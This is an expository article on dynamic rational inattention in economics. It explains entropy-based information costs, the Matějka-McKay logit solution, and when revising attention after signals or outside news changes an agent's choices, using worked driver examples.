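# Dynamic rational inattention: how an agent redirects attention as information arrives

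## What does a rationally inattentive agent choose?

Rational inattention is an economic theory of agents who cannot take in all the information available to them, so they choose which part to take in. Christopher Sims proposed it in two papers, from 1998 and 2003, and researchers have since applied it to pricing, saving, investment, hiring and voting. Many other models of imperfect information fix in advance what the agent sees, but a rationally inattentive agent chooses what to learn. She makes the effort to learn it, then acts as well as she can on what she has learned. She still makes mistakes, but in choosing what to learn she also chooses which mistakes to guard against.

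In the simplest version, the agent decides once what to pay attention to, learns something and acts. Dynamic versions let her decide again whenever she learns something or news reaches her from outside. They reuse every part of the simplest version, so that version comes first.

### A driver and two roads

A driver has to take either a north road or a south road. Exactly one of them is clear, and she does not know which. Taking the clear road is worth 1 to her, and taking the jammed one is worth 0. The *state* is the fact that determines the value of each action and that the agent does not know, in this case which road is clear. Her *prior* is the probability she assigns to each state before learning anything, here 50% each.

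A *signal* is a random message whose probabilities depend on the state. Suppose a radio report correctly names the clear road 73.1% of the time, whichever road it is. If the driver hears "north", she uses Bayes' rule to update her probabilities from 50:50 to a *posterior* of roughly 73:27 in favour of north. If she hears "south", her posterior is 27:73. For any signal, the average of the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, equals the prior, so she can't expect a message to move her beliefs in a particular direction on average.

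A signal is valuable only if it can change what the agent does. The same report would not help a driver who starts out 80% sure of the north road. She would be 92% sure after "north" and still 60% sure after "south", so she would drive north either way.

The agent chooses what to attend to by choosing a signal, and the theory lets her choose any signal. In *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) treat this freedom as the main difference from other models of information acquisition, in which the agent can typically get information in only one form.

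One signal ranks above another in the *Blackwell order*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, if every decision maker would find it at least as useful. For example, suppose a second report names the clear road only 60% of the time. Anyone who hears the better report can imitate the worse one by randomly reversing what they hear about 28% of the time, so nobody could do better with the worse one.

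Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Suppose one friend phones on half of the days when the north road is clear and never otherwise, and a second friend does the same for the south road. Someone who has business only in the north, and who will set out only if she is certain the road is clear, needs the first friend and has no use for the second. The reverse is true for someone in the same position whose business is in the south. To assign a cost to every signal, the theory therefore needs a numerical measure as well as an order.

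### Entropy and mutual information

The usual number comes from Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

At 50:50, the driver's entropy is ln 2 (about 0.693), the maximum for two states. It is about 0.582 at 73.1:26.9 and zero when the driver is certain.

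*Mutual information* is the amount by which a signal is expected to reduce entropy. Either message from the radio lowers the driver's entropy from 0.693 to 0.582, so the report carries 0.111 units of information. With base-2 logarithms, this is 0.16 bits out of the 1 bit there was to learn. A signal that ranks higher in the Blackwell order carries at least as much information as one that ranks lower.

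Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), suggest why effort might follow this measure. If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions of her own design, and each question takes the same effort, the expected number she needs is proportional to mutual information. A signal carrying 0.16 of a bit corresponds to less than one question, so this interpretation fits best when she faces the same kind of problem many times and can spread her questions over the whole batch. Entropy also adds up over successive steps of learning (the chain rule), which matters a good deal once attention becomes dynamic.

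A known weakness of mutual information is that it depends on the probabilities of the states but not on how alike they look. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe experiments in which people judge the number of balls in a display. Telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, yet with equal priors mutual information assigns both tasks the same cost. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend it as a benchmark that is most plausible when the information is already well presented or when the agent can ask exactly what she wants to know.

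### The static problem and its solution

In the *static model* the agent first chooses one signal, already knowing how she will respond to each of its messages. A message arrives, she bears the cost and forms her posterior. Then she acts, with no further choice of signal. Her aim is to maximise

expected payoff − λ × mutual information,

where λ is the price of a unit of information in units of payoff.

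Most possible signals waste attention. Suppose two messages both send the driver north, one leaving her fairly sure and the other very sure. Telling them apart takes attention but doesn't change what she does, so she could merge them into one message and get the same expected payoff with less attention. An optimal signal therefore needs at most one message per action, and each message amounts to a recommendation. So the agent may as well directly choose the probability p(a|θ) with which she takes action a in state θ.

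Write q(a) for the average of p(a|θ) over the states, weighted by the prior. This is her *default rule*: how often she takes each action when nobody conditions on the state. Mutual information then equals the average of ln[p(a|θ)/q(a)] over states and actions, so she pays for making her behaviour in particular states differ from her behaviour on average. Raising p(a|θ) a little brings in the payoff u(a,θ) and costs λ ln[p(a|θ)/q(a)] at the margin. At the optimum the difference between the two must be equal for all the actions she uses in that state, since otherwise she would shift probability from one to another. Solving for p gives the formula of Matějka and McKay:

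p(a|θ) = q(a) exp(u(a,θ)/λ) ÷ [the sum of q(b) exp(u(b,θ)/λ) over all actions b],

or, more briefly, p(a|θ) ∝ q(a) exp(u(a,θ)/λ).

Without the q terms, this is the multinomial logit, a standard formula in applied work for how people choose among discrete options. It is usually derived by assuming that random noise with a particular distribution affects the agent's tastes. Here the randomness comes from information she chose not to acquire. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) extends the result from finite lists of actions to much more general sets, including continuous ones.

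The q terms favour actions that are likely on average. Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016) explain this in *Rational Inattention Dynamics* by treating the agent as if she sets a default rule before the state is known, then observes the state and incurs a cost for every departure from the default. Choosing an action she rarely takes requires a large departure, which she makes only when the payoff is high enough. In terms of information, a message that leads her to a rare action has to change her beliefs a lot, and such messages have a high information cost. The effect is the same as adding λ ln q(a) to the payoff of each action in every state. This term is slightly negative for common actions and very negative for rare ones.

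The default rule q is part of the solution, and it is the hard part to find because it seldom has a closed form. The agent picks the q that makes the whole plan best. For some actions the best q is zero, so she never considers them.

### What the driver buys

For the driver, symmetry settles q at one half for each road. Set λ = 1. The probability of taking the clear road is then

e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰) = e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731,

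which is where the radio report's odd figure came from. The information costs 0.111, so she nets about 0.620. Other levels of accuracy do worse:

| Chance of taking the clear road | Cost of the information | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (a pure guess) | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.650 | 0.046 | 0.604 |
| 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.800 | 0.193 | 0.607 |
| 1.000 (certainty) | 0.693 | 0.307 |

Becoming certain would leave her worse off than guessing. The marginal cost of accuracy is zero at 50:50 and grows without limit near certainty, so at these odds she always acquires some information, but never enough to be certain. If information costs half as much, her accuracy rises to 0.881; if it costs twice as much, it falls to 0.622. Only the ratio of payoff to λ enters the formula, so doubling the payoff has the same effect on her choices as halving the cost of information.

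If the prior is instead 60:40 in favour of the north road, she still acquires information that leaves her 73.1% sure of whichever road she takes, but she now takes the north road 72% of the time. She picks it with probability 0.87 when north is clear and 0.48 when south is clear. The default rule works like a bonus of about 0.93 for the north road in both states, which nearly cancels the one-point gain from going south when south is clear. Once her prior for north passes 73.1%, she stops acquiring information and always takes the north road.

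This adaptation distinguishes the model from ordinary logit, in which the tilt towards an action stays the same when the situation changes. A puzzle from the economist Gérard Debreu shows the difference. A commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and then the company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Ordinary logit predicts that she will take each of the three a third of the time. A rationally inattentive commuter who knows the buses are equally good has no reason to learn which is which. Matějka and McKay show that she can ignore the duplicate, so she still takes the train half the time.

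### What Sims set out to explain

Sims wanted to explain why prices, spending and other economic quantities respond slowly and smoothly to changes elsewhere in the economy but also jump about for unrelated reasons. Economists had modelled the slowness with costs of changing a price, costs of adjustment and delays in information. Looking back on the two papers, Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, argued that these devices match both the slowness and the jumps only through elaborate schemes that are hard to connect to anything observable. A limit on attention could produce both with far fewer free parameters.

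In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) let actions depend on observations only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity, and found that this constraint could have much the same effect as an adjustment cost. Shannon capacity is the greatest amount of mutual information that a channel can carry between its input and its output, which is what the advertised speed of an internet connection measures.

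Maćkowiak and colleagues consider a manager who sets a price. The ideal price moves one for one with some market condition, her loss is r times the squared error, and her prior about the condition is normal with variance σ². Her best signal is the true condition plus normal noise, and on average her price moves by a fraction 1 − λ/(2rσ²) of the ideal change, or not at all if that number is negative. With λ, r and σ² all equal to 1, the price makes half the ideal move, plus random error. If the variance rises to 4, it makes seven eighths of the move. The manager therefore responds more strongly to volatile conditions than to stable ones, and the model produces this difference without assuming a separate adjustment cost for each condition.

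Sims gave the agent a fixed capacity for processing information, while later papers mostly subtract λ per unit of information from her payoff. Within any single problem the two approaches are equivalent, with λ equal to the marginal value of capacity. They differ when the problem changes, because an agent can respond to higher stakes by paying more attention only if she isn't already at a fixed limit.

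Sims also specified that he meant information that is freely available but takes effort to absorb. A clinical trial of a new drug and a step outside to check for rain each yield one bit if the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. A cost based on bits would be the same for both, even though the trial is far more expensive. Sims thought bits were usually the wrong measure for such expensive investigations.

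### Acts, menus and axioms

Part of the later literature infers attention from choices, using terms from decision theory. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. "Take the north road" is an act whose outcome is an easy trip in one state and a jam in the other. A *menu* is a set of acts that the agent will later choose from. The driver has a menu of two acts if she keeps both roads open, and promising to collect a passenger on the north road reduces it to one. If she expects to learn something before she leaves, she has a reason to prefer the larger menu, and what she would give up to keep it is a clue to how much she expects to learn.

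An *axiom*, in this setting, is a condition that an observer could check from the agent's choices alone. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a famous one, that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options should not depend on which other options are available. A *representation theorem* proves that choices obey stated axioms exactly when they maximise a stated formula. Luce proved a closely related result about choice probabilities. If every option has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities satisfy his axiom exactly when they follow the ordinary logit formula. Theorems of this sort make a claim about unobservable mental costs testable, because choices that violate the axioms would refute it. Several authors have found such axioms for attention.

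Ordinary records of choice often can't separate what people want from what they perceive, which is the problem Caplin (2016) starts from in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. A driver stuck on the north road may have misjudged the traffic, or she may like the view. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, therefore use richer data that record the true state alongside each action. With enough of these records, the observer can estimate how often the driver goes north when north is clear and how often when it is jammed. These two frequencies are the p(a|θ) of the static problem.

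## Why can attention not be revised in a static model?

The driver who chooses a report that is right 73.1% of the time makes her only decision about attention before she has learned anything. She then hears the message and takes a road. She has already incurred the information cost, which doesn't depend on the road she takes, so she only has to pick an action. Matějka and McKay treat this last stage as a standard choice under uncertainty, like those in models without attention. If the message leaves her less sure than she would like, she still has to drive off, because the model has no later date on which she could gather more information.

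An agent in a static model still plans ahead, because she thinks through every message and her response to it before she chooses the signal. She can also adapt her attention to the menu, the stakes and her prior. Her attention is fixed only in the sense that it can't change between the choice of a signal and the action. *Foundations for Optimal Inattention* (Ellis, 2017) uses "fixed attention" differently, for an agent who studies the same thing whatever menu she faces.

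### Own results and outside news

An agent who has started to learn can get new information from her own signal or from outside news, which arrives whether or not she was paying attention. Steiner and colleagues separate these two sources in their dynamic model. In each period, the agent chooses a costly signal, acts, and then observes something for free, such as the payoff she has just received. Her next choice of signal can depend on everything she has seen so far, from either source. She designs the costly signal herself, but her choice of what to study does not affect the free observation.

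An agent can also respond to new information without changing her mind. A *contingent attention plan* is a rule for what to attend to next after each possible history of signals and news. Suppose the driver decides at breakfast to phone about a bridge, and to phone about the detours if the bridge is closed. When she makes the second call, her attention has moved, but she is still following the plan she made at breakfast. Revising the plan would mean hearing that the bridge is closed and then wanting to do something else.

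An agent who maximises expected payoff minus cost, updates by Bayes' rule and faces the costs she foresaw has no reason to revise an optimal plan. If a different continuation were better after some history that has positive probability, she could have raised the plan's value by including it from the start, so the original plan would not have been optimal. Decision theorists call the underlying requirement *dynamic consistency*, which means that preferences after an event agree with the plans made for that event beforehand.

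The requirement can fail when news changes costs as well as beliefs. Gu and Chan (2024), in *Complexity Aversion*, describe an investor who finds it costly to consider acts with many different outcomes. There are three equally likely states of the economy. A safe investment pays 2 in all of them, and another pays 1, 3 and 4. The plan "stay safe, but switch to the other investment in the middle state" pays 2, 3 and 2. Its average payoff exceeds that of always staying safe by 1/3, but the investor has to keep two outcomes in mind instead of one. If that costs her 1/2, she rejects the plan. Then she learns that the middle state is the true one. Each investment now has only one possible outcome, so she prefers the one that pays 3 and makes the switch she had earlier rejected.

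That is revision in the strict sense. The agent of Steiner and colleagues, by contrast, constantly redirects her attention by following a good plan. A static model allows neither, but contingent plans are much easier to accommodate than they look.

### A plan folded into one signal

Suppose the driver's usual route crosses a bridge that is closed on 20% of days. When it is closed, she has to choose between two detours. Exactly one is clear, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. Both are so long that she wants to take one only when the bridge is closed. She can make one phone call to learn whether the bridge is open and another to learn which detour is clear, and each call costs 1.

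If she has to commit to both calls in advance, she pays 2 every day, even though the call about the detours is useless on four days out of five. If she can wait for the news about the bridge, she pays 1 for that call and makes the other one only when the bridge is closed, so her average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. Calling about the detours first saves nothing, because she still needs to know about the bridge whichever detour is clear.

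It looks as if a static model must charge her 2. But consider what she knows by the time she sets off under the cheaper plan. She knows one of three things:

- the bridge is open (probability 0.8);
- the bridge is closed and the north detour is clear (0.1);
- the bridge is closed and the south detour is clear (0.1).

This is a signal with three messages whose probabilities depend on the state, so a static model that lets the agent choose any signal already includes it. She can choose it in a single step. Making both calls every day gives her a signal with four messages. Two of them differ only in which detour is clear on a day when she will use neither, and an optimal static signal would merge those two anyway.

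Mutual information even measures the reduction in information correctly. The four-message signal carries 1.722 bits and the three-message signal carries 0.922. Counting call by call also gives 0.922 bits, because entropy adds up over steps. The bridge accounts for 0.722 bits, and the detours account for one bit on a fifth of days, or 0.2 bits on average.

The same folding works for much longer investigations. In the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 model of sequential sampling, an investigator takes observations one at a time and decides after each whether to stop. *The Cost of Information* (2018) points out that every stopping strategy in this model corresponds to a signal, defined by how likely the strategy is to end in each possible result in each state. The signal's cost is the price per observation times the expected number of observations, so Wald's model implicitly prices a whole family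 of signals.

Static timing therefore does not limit what the agent can eventually know. The timing restriction matters only if the static model assigns the signal the wrong information cost, leaves the signal out, or ignores the time it takes to produce.

The price of information can change what the driver does. Suppose a wrong turn (a closed bridge or a jammed detour) costs her 7.5. If she learns nothing and heads for the bridge, she loses 1.5 on average. An economist who prices full information at 2 will predict that she learns nothing. Phoning only about the bridge isn't worth it either, since she would pay 1 for the call and lose another 0.75 on average by guessing between the detours. At the correct price of 1.2, she does phone and never takes a wrong turn. The static model predicts this correctly if its cost function includes the savings from learning in a sensible order.

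Some models leave out the signal the driver needs. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that entropy presupposes that an agent can learn which group of states she is in without learning more about the states within it, and that this may not always be possible. Several papers also assume that signals about separate facts are separate. For example, a firm setting its price gets one signal about its own costs and demand and another about the wider economy, but cannot get a single signal about the combination it cares about. This assumption rules out the driver's three-message signal, in which what she learns about the detours depends on the bridge. A static agent would then have to learn about the detours every day or never. An agent who can learn in steps avoids this problem by checking the bridge first.

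Steps also take time. If each call lasts five minutes and the driver has to leave in five minutes, she can only learn from both if they are made at once, perhaps with a friend's help, and the cost really is 2. When she has more time, the static model can correctly describe what she ends up knowing but still miss how she learned it. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018) criticizes the rational inattention model for leaving out how people allocate attention from moment to moment. Predicting which call comes first, or how long she waits before acting, requires a model that includes this process.

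### When the news comes from outside

Combining a plan into one signal works less well when the agent is waiting for something she doesn't control. Suppose the original driver again faces two roads, with even odds on which is clear, a payoff of 1 for taking the clear road, and λ = 1, but a free radio bulletin now airs just before she leaves. With probability one half, the bulletin correctly names the clear road. Otherwise, it doesn't mention the traffic. Whether it mentions the traffic is independent of which road is clear, so if it doesn't, her odds are still even.

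Suppose first that she has to choose her signal before the bulletin. Let a be the probability that the signal points to the clear road. Its cost is the fall in entropy from even odds,

I(a) = ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

Half the time the bulletin gives her the answer and the signal was unnecessary. The other half she relies on the signal. She pays for it in both cases, so her expected value is

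½ × 1 + ½ × a − I(a).

A little more accuracy now brings in only ½ per unit, since she uses it only half the time. It costs ln[a/(1 − a)] per unit at the margin. Setting the two equal gives

a = e^½ ÷ (1 + e^½) ≈ 0.622.

She chose the same accuracy earlier, when she had no bulletin and information cost twice as much. The signal costs 0.030, so the total is 0.5 + 0.311 − 0.030 = 0.781.

Now suppose she chooses the signal after the bulletin. If the bulletin has named the clear road, she acquires no signal and gets 1. If it hasn't, she faces the same static problem she would face without bulletins, so she chooses a signal with an accuracy of 0.731 and nets 0.620. Her expected value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.620 = 0.810.

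| What she does | Accuracy when no news comes | Expected cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays no attention | 0.500 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Buys the 0.731 signal before the bulletin | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.755 |
| Buys the best signal before the bulletin | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.781 |
| Chooses after the bulletin | 0.731 | 0.055 | 0.810 |

The difference between 0.781 and 0.810 is 0.029, and it has two sources of nearly equal size. If she kept the accuracy at 0.622 but acquired information only when the bulletin failed to help, she would avoid half of the 0.030 information cost, or about 0.015. She would also want more information, since none of it would be wasted, and raising accuracy from 0.622 to 0.731 on the days without news adds another 0.014. Her average information cost is therefore higher than that of the driver who has to choose early, 0.055 against 0.030, but she is still better off.

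The gap is largest when the chance of useful news is about 50%. At 10% or 90% it shrinks to about 0.01, because the driver can plan for the likely case and rarely regrets it. It disappears when she knows in advance whether the bulletin will help.

The driver who chooses late hasn't revised anything either. She could have written down her rule the night before: take the road the radio names, and if it names none, choose the signal with accuracy 0.731. The 0.029 is the value of being able to follow that rule.

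On paper, a single signal could do the same job, as it did for the bridge, but its reliability would have to depend on something that hasn't happened yet. It would have to be right 73.1% of the time on days when the bulletin is going to be useless, and pure noise on days when the bulletin is going to name the road. If the economist counts the bulletin as part of the state, the mutual information of this signal is half of 0.111, and the static model delivers 0.810. Steiner and colleagues exclude such signals from their model, in which a signal can depend on past and present states but not on future ones. For outside news, then, timing is a constraint that a richer set of signals doesn't remove.

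A static model can handle news that arrives before the agent chooses her signal, because the news just changes her prior. It has trouble only with news that arrives after she chooses the signal and before she acts. Even then, an agent who expects the news will respond in advance. The prospect of a free bulletin lowers the early driver's accuracy from 0.731 to 0.622 on days when no help comes. Steiner and colleagues find a stronger version of this effect with repeated choices, where free information can make the agent's actions less likely to match the state than if she had to acquire all her information herself.

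### When fixed attention is a fair description

Sometimes people have to choose what to learn in a single decision. A company that commissions a report specifies the question and the standard of evidence, agrees a price and waits for the answer. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) analyses the supplier's side of such an arrangement. Its example is a product-testing laboratory that pays a fixed cost per observation and samples step by step until it has produced the information it planned to produce. The laboratory can adjust its sampling as results come in, but its client sees one signal at one price and can't order a different report if it hears something relevant during the tests. The static model therefore fits the client well but not the laboratory.

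Urgency has a similar effect. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2014) model people who prepare today for two situations that may arise tomorrow, normal times and a rare event. People plan an action for each situation, but they have to divide their limited capacity for processing information between the two before they know which will occur. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt justify this timing by the need to act quickly once the rare event occurs. Their example is the nuclear accident at Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power. The staff had to vent a reactor without electricity, and the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so.

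In the basic version of their model, each extra unit of attention to a situation removes the same fraction of the remaining expected loss there. People therefore divide their attention so that probability times expected loss is the same in both situations, unless one is so unlikely that they ignore it. If an event is a thousand times less likely than normal times, the expected loss when it happens is a thousand times larger. This ratio depends on people having to think in advance, and the two economists also propose an extension in which people can process more information after the event has begun.

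How much thinking people can postpone varies a great deal. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2009), in *Thinking Ahead*, start from the observation that people generally don't work out a complete plan of action, but think about the important decisions now and leave the others until they arise. Someone with a week to respond to a rare event can study it then, and a model that fixes her attention beforehand will make her look less prepared than she is. Fixed attention is a much more accurate assumption for the operator of an overheating reactor, who has little time to think. In the model of *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, attention is fixed within each round but can change between rounds. People ignore sufficiently unlikely events, so when one occurs it leaves them more uncertain than before, and that uncertainty makes it harder to focus their preparation for the next round.

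The remaining case, and probably the most common, is routine. Maćkowiak and colleagues think that rational inattention applies best to decisions people make repeatedly, because they can work out a good strategy once and reuse it with little effort. A manager who reads hundreds of job applications a day knows which parts of a CV to look at. Her routine may well have steps, such as checking references only when the experience looks right, but it can be represented as a single signal, just as the driver's phone calls can. Drivers likewise know where to look for road signs. But Maćkowiak and colleagues add that if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control, a driver is unlikely to pick out at once the information that would help her most.

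## When does the chance to revise change nothing?

The driver's phone calls about the bridge and the detours carried 0.922 bits on average, the same as the single signal that can replace them. The two amounts would match with any other numbers, because mutual information always adds up over steps. Many other information costs add up in the same way. With any such cost, an agent who acts only once gains nothing from being able to choose a new signal after seeing each one, provided that waiting is free, she can choose any signal, and no outside news arrives.

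### The chain rule

Suppose an agent sees a signal s₁ and then a second signal s₂, which she may choose in the light of s₁. The chain rule for mutual information is

I(θ; s₁ and s₂) = I(θ; s₁) + I(θ; s₂ given s₁).

The last term is the information she expects from s₂ once she has seen s₁, averaged over the possible results of s₁.

The rule follows from adding up the reductions in her entropy, which is H₀ at the start and averages H₁ after s₁ and H₂ after both signals. The first signal carries H₀ − H₁ and the second adds H₁ − H₂. H₁ cancels from the sum, leaving H₀ − H₂, which is what the two signals would carry if they arrived together. In a longer sequence, all the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. The rule also covers an agent who stops early, because her remaining steps carry no information.

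In the driver's case, let A be whether the bridge is open and B be which detour is clear. The bridge is closed on 20% of days.

| Stage | Average uncertainty left (bits) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any call | 1.722 | – |
| After the call about A | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| After the call about B, made only if the bridge is closed | 0.800 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.200 |

The single three-message signal gives the same total. The state fully determines the message, so the information the signal carries equals the entropy of the message, which is 0.258 + 0.332 + 0.332 = 0.922 bits.

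The rule concerns averages. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, point out that a particular piece of news can increase entropy. A driver who is 80% sure of the north road has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The radio report is right 73.1% of the time. If it names the south road, she is only 60% sure of the north road and her entropy rises to 0.97 bits. Before hearing the report, she expects it to lower her entropy by 0.10 bits, and that expected fall is its cost to her. For a driver with even odds, the same report costs 0.16 bits.

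### One signal or many

It follows that several rounds of attention are no better than one. The agent could always do all her learning in the first round, so extra rounds can't hurt her. A single signal can also replace any contingent attention plan, as it replaced the phone calls, and by the chain rule its information cost equals the plan's average information cost, so extra rounds don't help her. Steiner and colleagues, who credit the additivity result to Hobson (1969), conclude that the number of opportunities to learn before a one-time choice is irrelevant.

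The driver with two roads, even odds and λ = 1 chooses a signal that is right 73.1% of the time, at an information cost of 0.111. She could instead start with a signal that is right 60% of the time, which costs 0.020 and leaves her 60% sure that a particular road is clear. She could then acquire just enough information to become 73.1% sure of one road or the other, at a further cost of 0.091. The total cost is still 0.111, and she is just as likely to take the clear road. She is indifferent among countless such plans, so the equivalence does not determine which one she will follow.

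### Costs other than entropy

Nothing in the proof used the logarithms in Shannon's formula. It needed only a measure of uncertainty that stays the same from step to step. Call the measure Φ. It has to be concave, which guarantees that a signal never raises it on average. A cost is *uniformly posterior separable* if it equals

Φ(prior) − the average of Φ(posterior),

with the same Φ for every prior. For a prior p, beliefs q₁ after one signal and beliefs q₂ after two, the costs add up to

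[Φ(p) − average Φ(q₁)] + [average Φ(q₁) − average Φ(q₂)] = Φ(p) − average Φ(q₂).

Mutual information is the case in which Φ is entropy. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives variance as another natural choice. With two states coded 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.250 at even odds, 0.240 at 60:40 and 0.197 at 73.1:26.9. Under variance, the driver's two steps would cost 0.010 and 0.043, for a total of 0.053, the same as going straight to the end.

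Adding up over steps is a weaker property than adding up over separate facts. Caplin and colleagues discuss a family of measures called Tsallis entropy, one of which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. By this measure, the uncertainty about two fair coins is 0.75. Learning how one coin landed reduces it to 0.5, at a cost of 0.25, and learning about the other then costs 0.5. Learning about a given coin costs less if the agent does it first, but the total is 0.75 in either order. With Shannon entropy, learning about a coin costs one bit whether she does it first or second.

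The class also allows some states to be harder to tell apart than others, a difference that mutual information ignores. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) let the modeller group similar states, so that the agent first learns which group she is in and then learns about the states within it. If a unit of information has one fixed cost between groups and a higher one within them, the total cost is still the expected fall in a single measure, a weighted sum of uncertainty about the group and uncertainty about the state within it. Evidence that people find 49 balls hard to distinguish from 51 therefore counts against mutual information, but not necessarily against the equivalence of one signal and many.

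Bloedel and Zhong (2020) also prove the converse in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*. If, for every prior and signal, all ways of building up the signal in steps cost the same, then the cost must be uniformly posterior separable.

A cost based on the distance beliefs move, for example, does not qualify. Suppose the driver's cost were the expected size of the change in her probability for the north road. Going straight from 50% to 73.1% or 26.9% would cost 0.231. Stopping at 60% or 40% on the way would raise the total to 0.288, because her probability sometimes moves one way and then back. Frankel and Kamenica show that no measure of distance between beliefs gives the same expected total in every order of learning. They were studying the value of information rather than its cost, but the arithmetic is the same. Squared distance does give the same expected total in every order,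 which is possible because it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Here that total is the 0.053 from the variance example.

### When the order of learning matters

Caplin and colleagues also define a wider class of *posterior separable* costs, which allow a different measure of uncertainty for each prior. The agent's posterior after the first signal becomes her prior for the second, so the measure can change between the two. If it does, the middle terms no longer cancel, and Liang notes that the cost of two signals may depend on their order.

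For instance, suppose the driver wants to know both A and B. Each bit costs 1 while she is unsure about the bridge and ½ once she knows whether it is open, perhaps because she can then use a simpler map. Asking about the bridge first costs 0.722 + 0.5 = 1.222. Asking about the detours first costs 1 + 0.722 = 1.722, the same as asking about both at once. An economist who used this cost in a static model would overstate her total cost by half a unit.

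The cost function proposed in *The Cost of Information* raises a similar problem. It depends on how well a signal separates each pair of states, regardless of the agent's prior beliefs, and Liang lists it as posterior separable but not uniformly so. Suppose the function treats the two roads symmetrically and one radio report costs 1. A driver who is 80% sure of the north road plans to get a second, independent report only if the first one names the south road. She expects that to happen on 36% of days, so learning in steps costs 1.36 on average. A single signal that combines the two reports in the same way costs 1.50, because the function gives both states equal weight although she knows that one is much likelier. This gap matters for anyone using such a cost in a static model, and it is the starting point for deriving costs from step-by-step learning.

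### Why the best posteriors stay put

With a uniformly posterior separable cost, an agent who pauses partway through learning has no reason to change the beliefs she is aiming to reach. In the earlier examples, the driver's best signal leaves her 73.1% sure of one road or the other whether she starts at even odds or at 60:40.

Caplin and colleagues use a graph that shows why. The horizontal axis is the driver's probability for the north road, γ. Each road has a curve showing the expected payoff from taking it at that belief, plus Φ(γ). Choosing a signal means choosing points on these curves and joining them with a straight line. The driver's net payoff is the line's height at the prior minus Φ(prior), so she wants the line that is highest there.

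With λ = 1 and entropy as Φ, the highest line is flat at a height of 1.313. It touches the south curve at 26.9% and the north curve at 73.1%. Her net payoff is 1.313 − 0.693 = 0.620 at even odds and 1.313 − 0.673 = 0.640 at 60:40. Changing the prior doesn't move the curves, because Φ doesn't depend on it, so the same line is best for every prior between the two points where it touches them. Only the probabilities of ending up at each point change. Outside that range she learns nothing and acts at once.

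Caplin and colleagues call this property Locally Invariant Posteriors. With more than two states, "between" means the new prior is a weighted average of the old optimal posteriors. They show that if choices have this property and a posterior separable cost fits them, the cost can be taken to be uniformly posterior separable. The converse needs an extra regularity condition on the data, which Shannon's measure satisfies.

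### A free tip before attention is chosen

The same property determines how the driver responds to free information she receives before choosing a signal. Suppose a neighbour names a road and is right 60% of the time. The tip moves her belief to 60:40 in favour of that road, and she then gathers enough information to end up at the usual 73.1%.

When the north road is clear, the neighbour names it 60% of the time, and she then takes it with probability 0.873. The other 40% of the time he names the south road, and she takes the north road with probability 0.518. Her overall probability of taking the north road is 0.6 × 0.873 + 0.4 × 0.518 = 0.731, the same as without a neighbour.

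| Tip received before choosing a signal | Chance of taking the clear road | Cost of the information she buys | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.731 | 0.091 | 0.640 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |

Steiner and colleagues show more generally that if every possible free message leaves the agent's belief between her original optimal posteriors, her average behaviour in each state does not change. The free information replaces an equal amount that she would have bought, so its only benefit is a lower information cost. An economist who observed only the state of the roads and the driver's choices could not tell that the neighbour had given her a tip. The 80% tip does change her behaviour, because it moves her belief past 73.1%, so she follows it and buys no information.

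### What breaks the equivalence

If the cost is not proportional to mutual information, the agent may care how she divides her learning between rounds. Suppose the cost of each round is the square of the information acquired in it. Spreading the same information evenly over two rounds then halves the total cost. A fixed cost per round instead favours learning everything at once. Steiner and colleagues chose a cost proportional to the fall in entropy partly to avoid both incentives. They cite a 2001 model by Moscarini and Smith in which the cost rises more than proportionately with the amount of information, so the decision maker delays to spread out the learning.

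A capacity limit in each period also makes extra periods valuable, since information that doesn't fit into one can go into the next. In one application, Steiner and colleagues let an agent process at most κ units of information per period and charge her c for each period she waits. She earns 1 for matching a fixed state that is equally likely to be either of two. For a range of waiting costs, whenever she decides, she is right with probability

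e^(κ/c) ÷ (1 + e^(κ/c)).

This is the driver's static formula with λ = c/κ. A unit of information takes 1/κ periods to process, so she loses c/κ by waiting for it. But the static formula doesn't give the distribution of decision times. Decisions are slowest at intermediate capacity, because an agent with little capacity gains too little by waiting and one with a lot of capacity finishes quickly.

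Without a capacity limit, an agent who faces a waiting cost is no longer indifferent about when to learn. She does all her learning immediately, and the static solution still describes her choice.

Discounting changes the sum itself. If the agent weights costs in the next period by δ, two steps cost

[Φ(p) − average Φ(q₁)] + δ[average Φ(q₁) − average Φ(q₂)],

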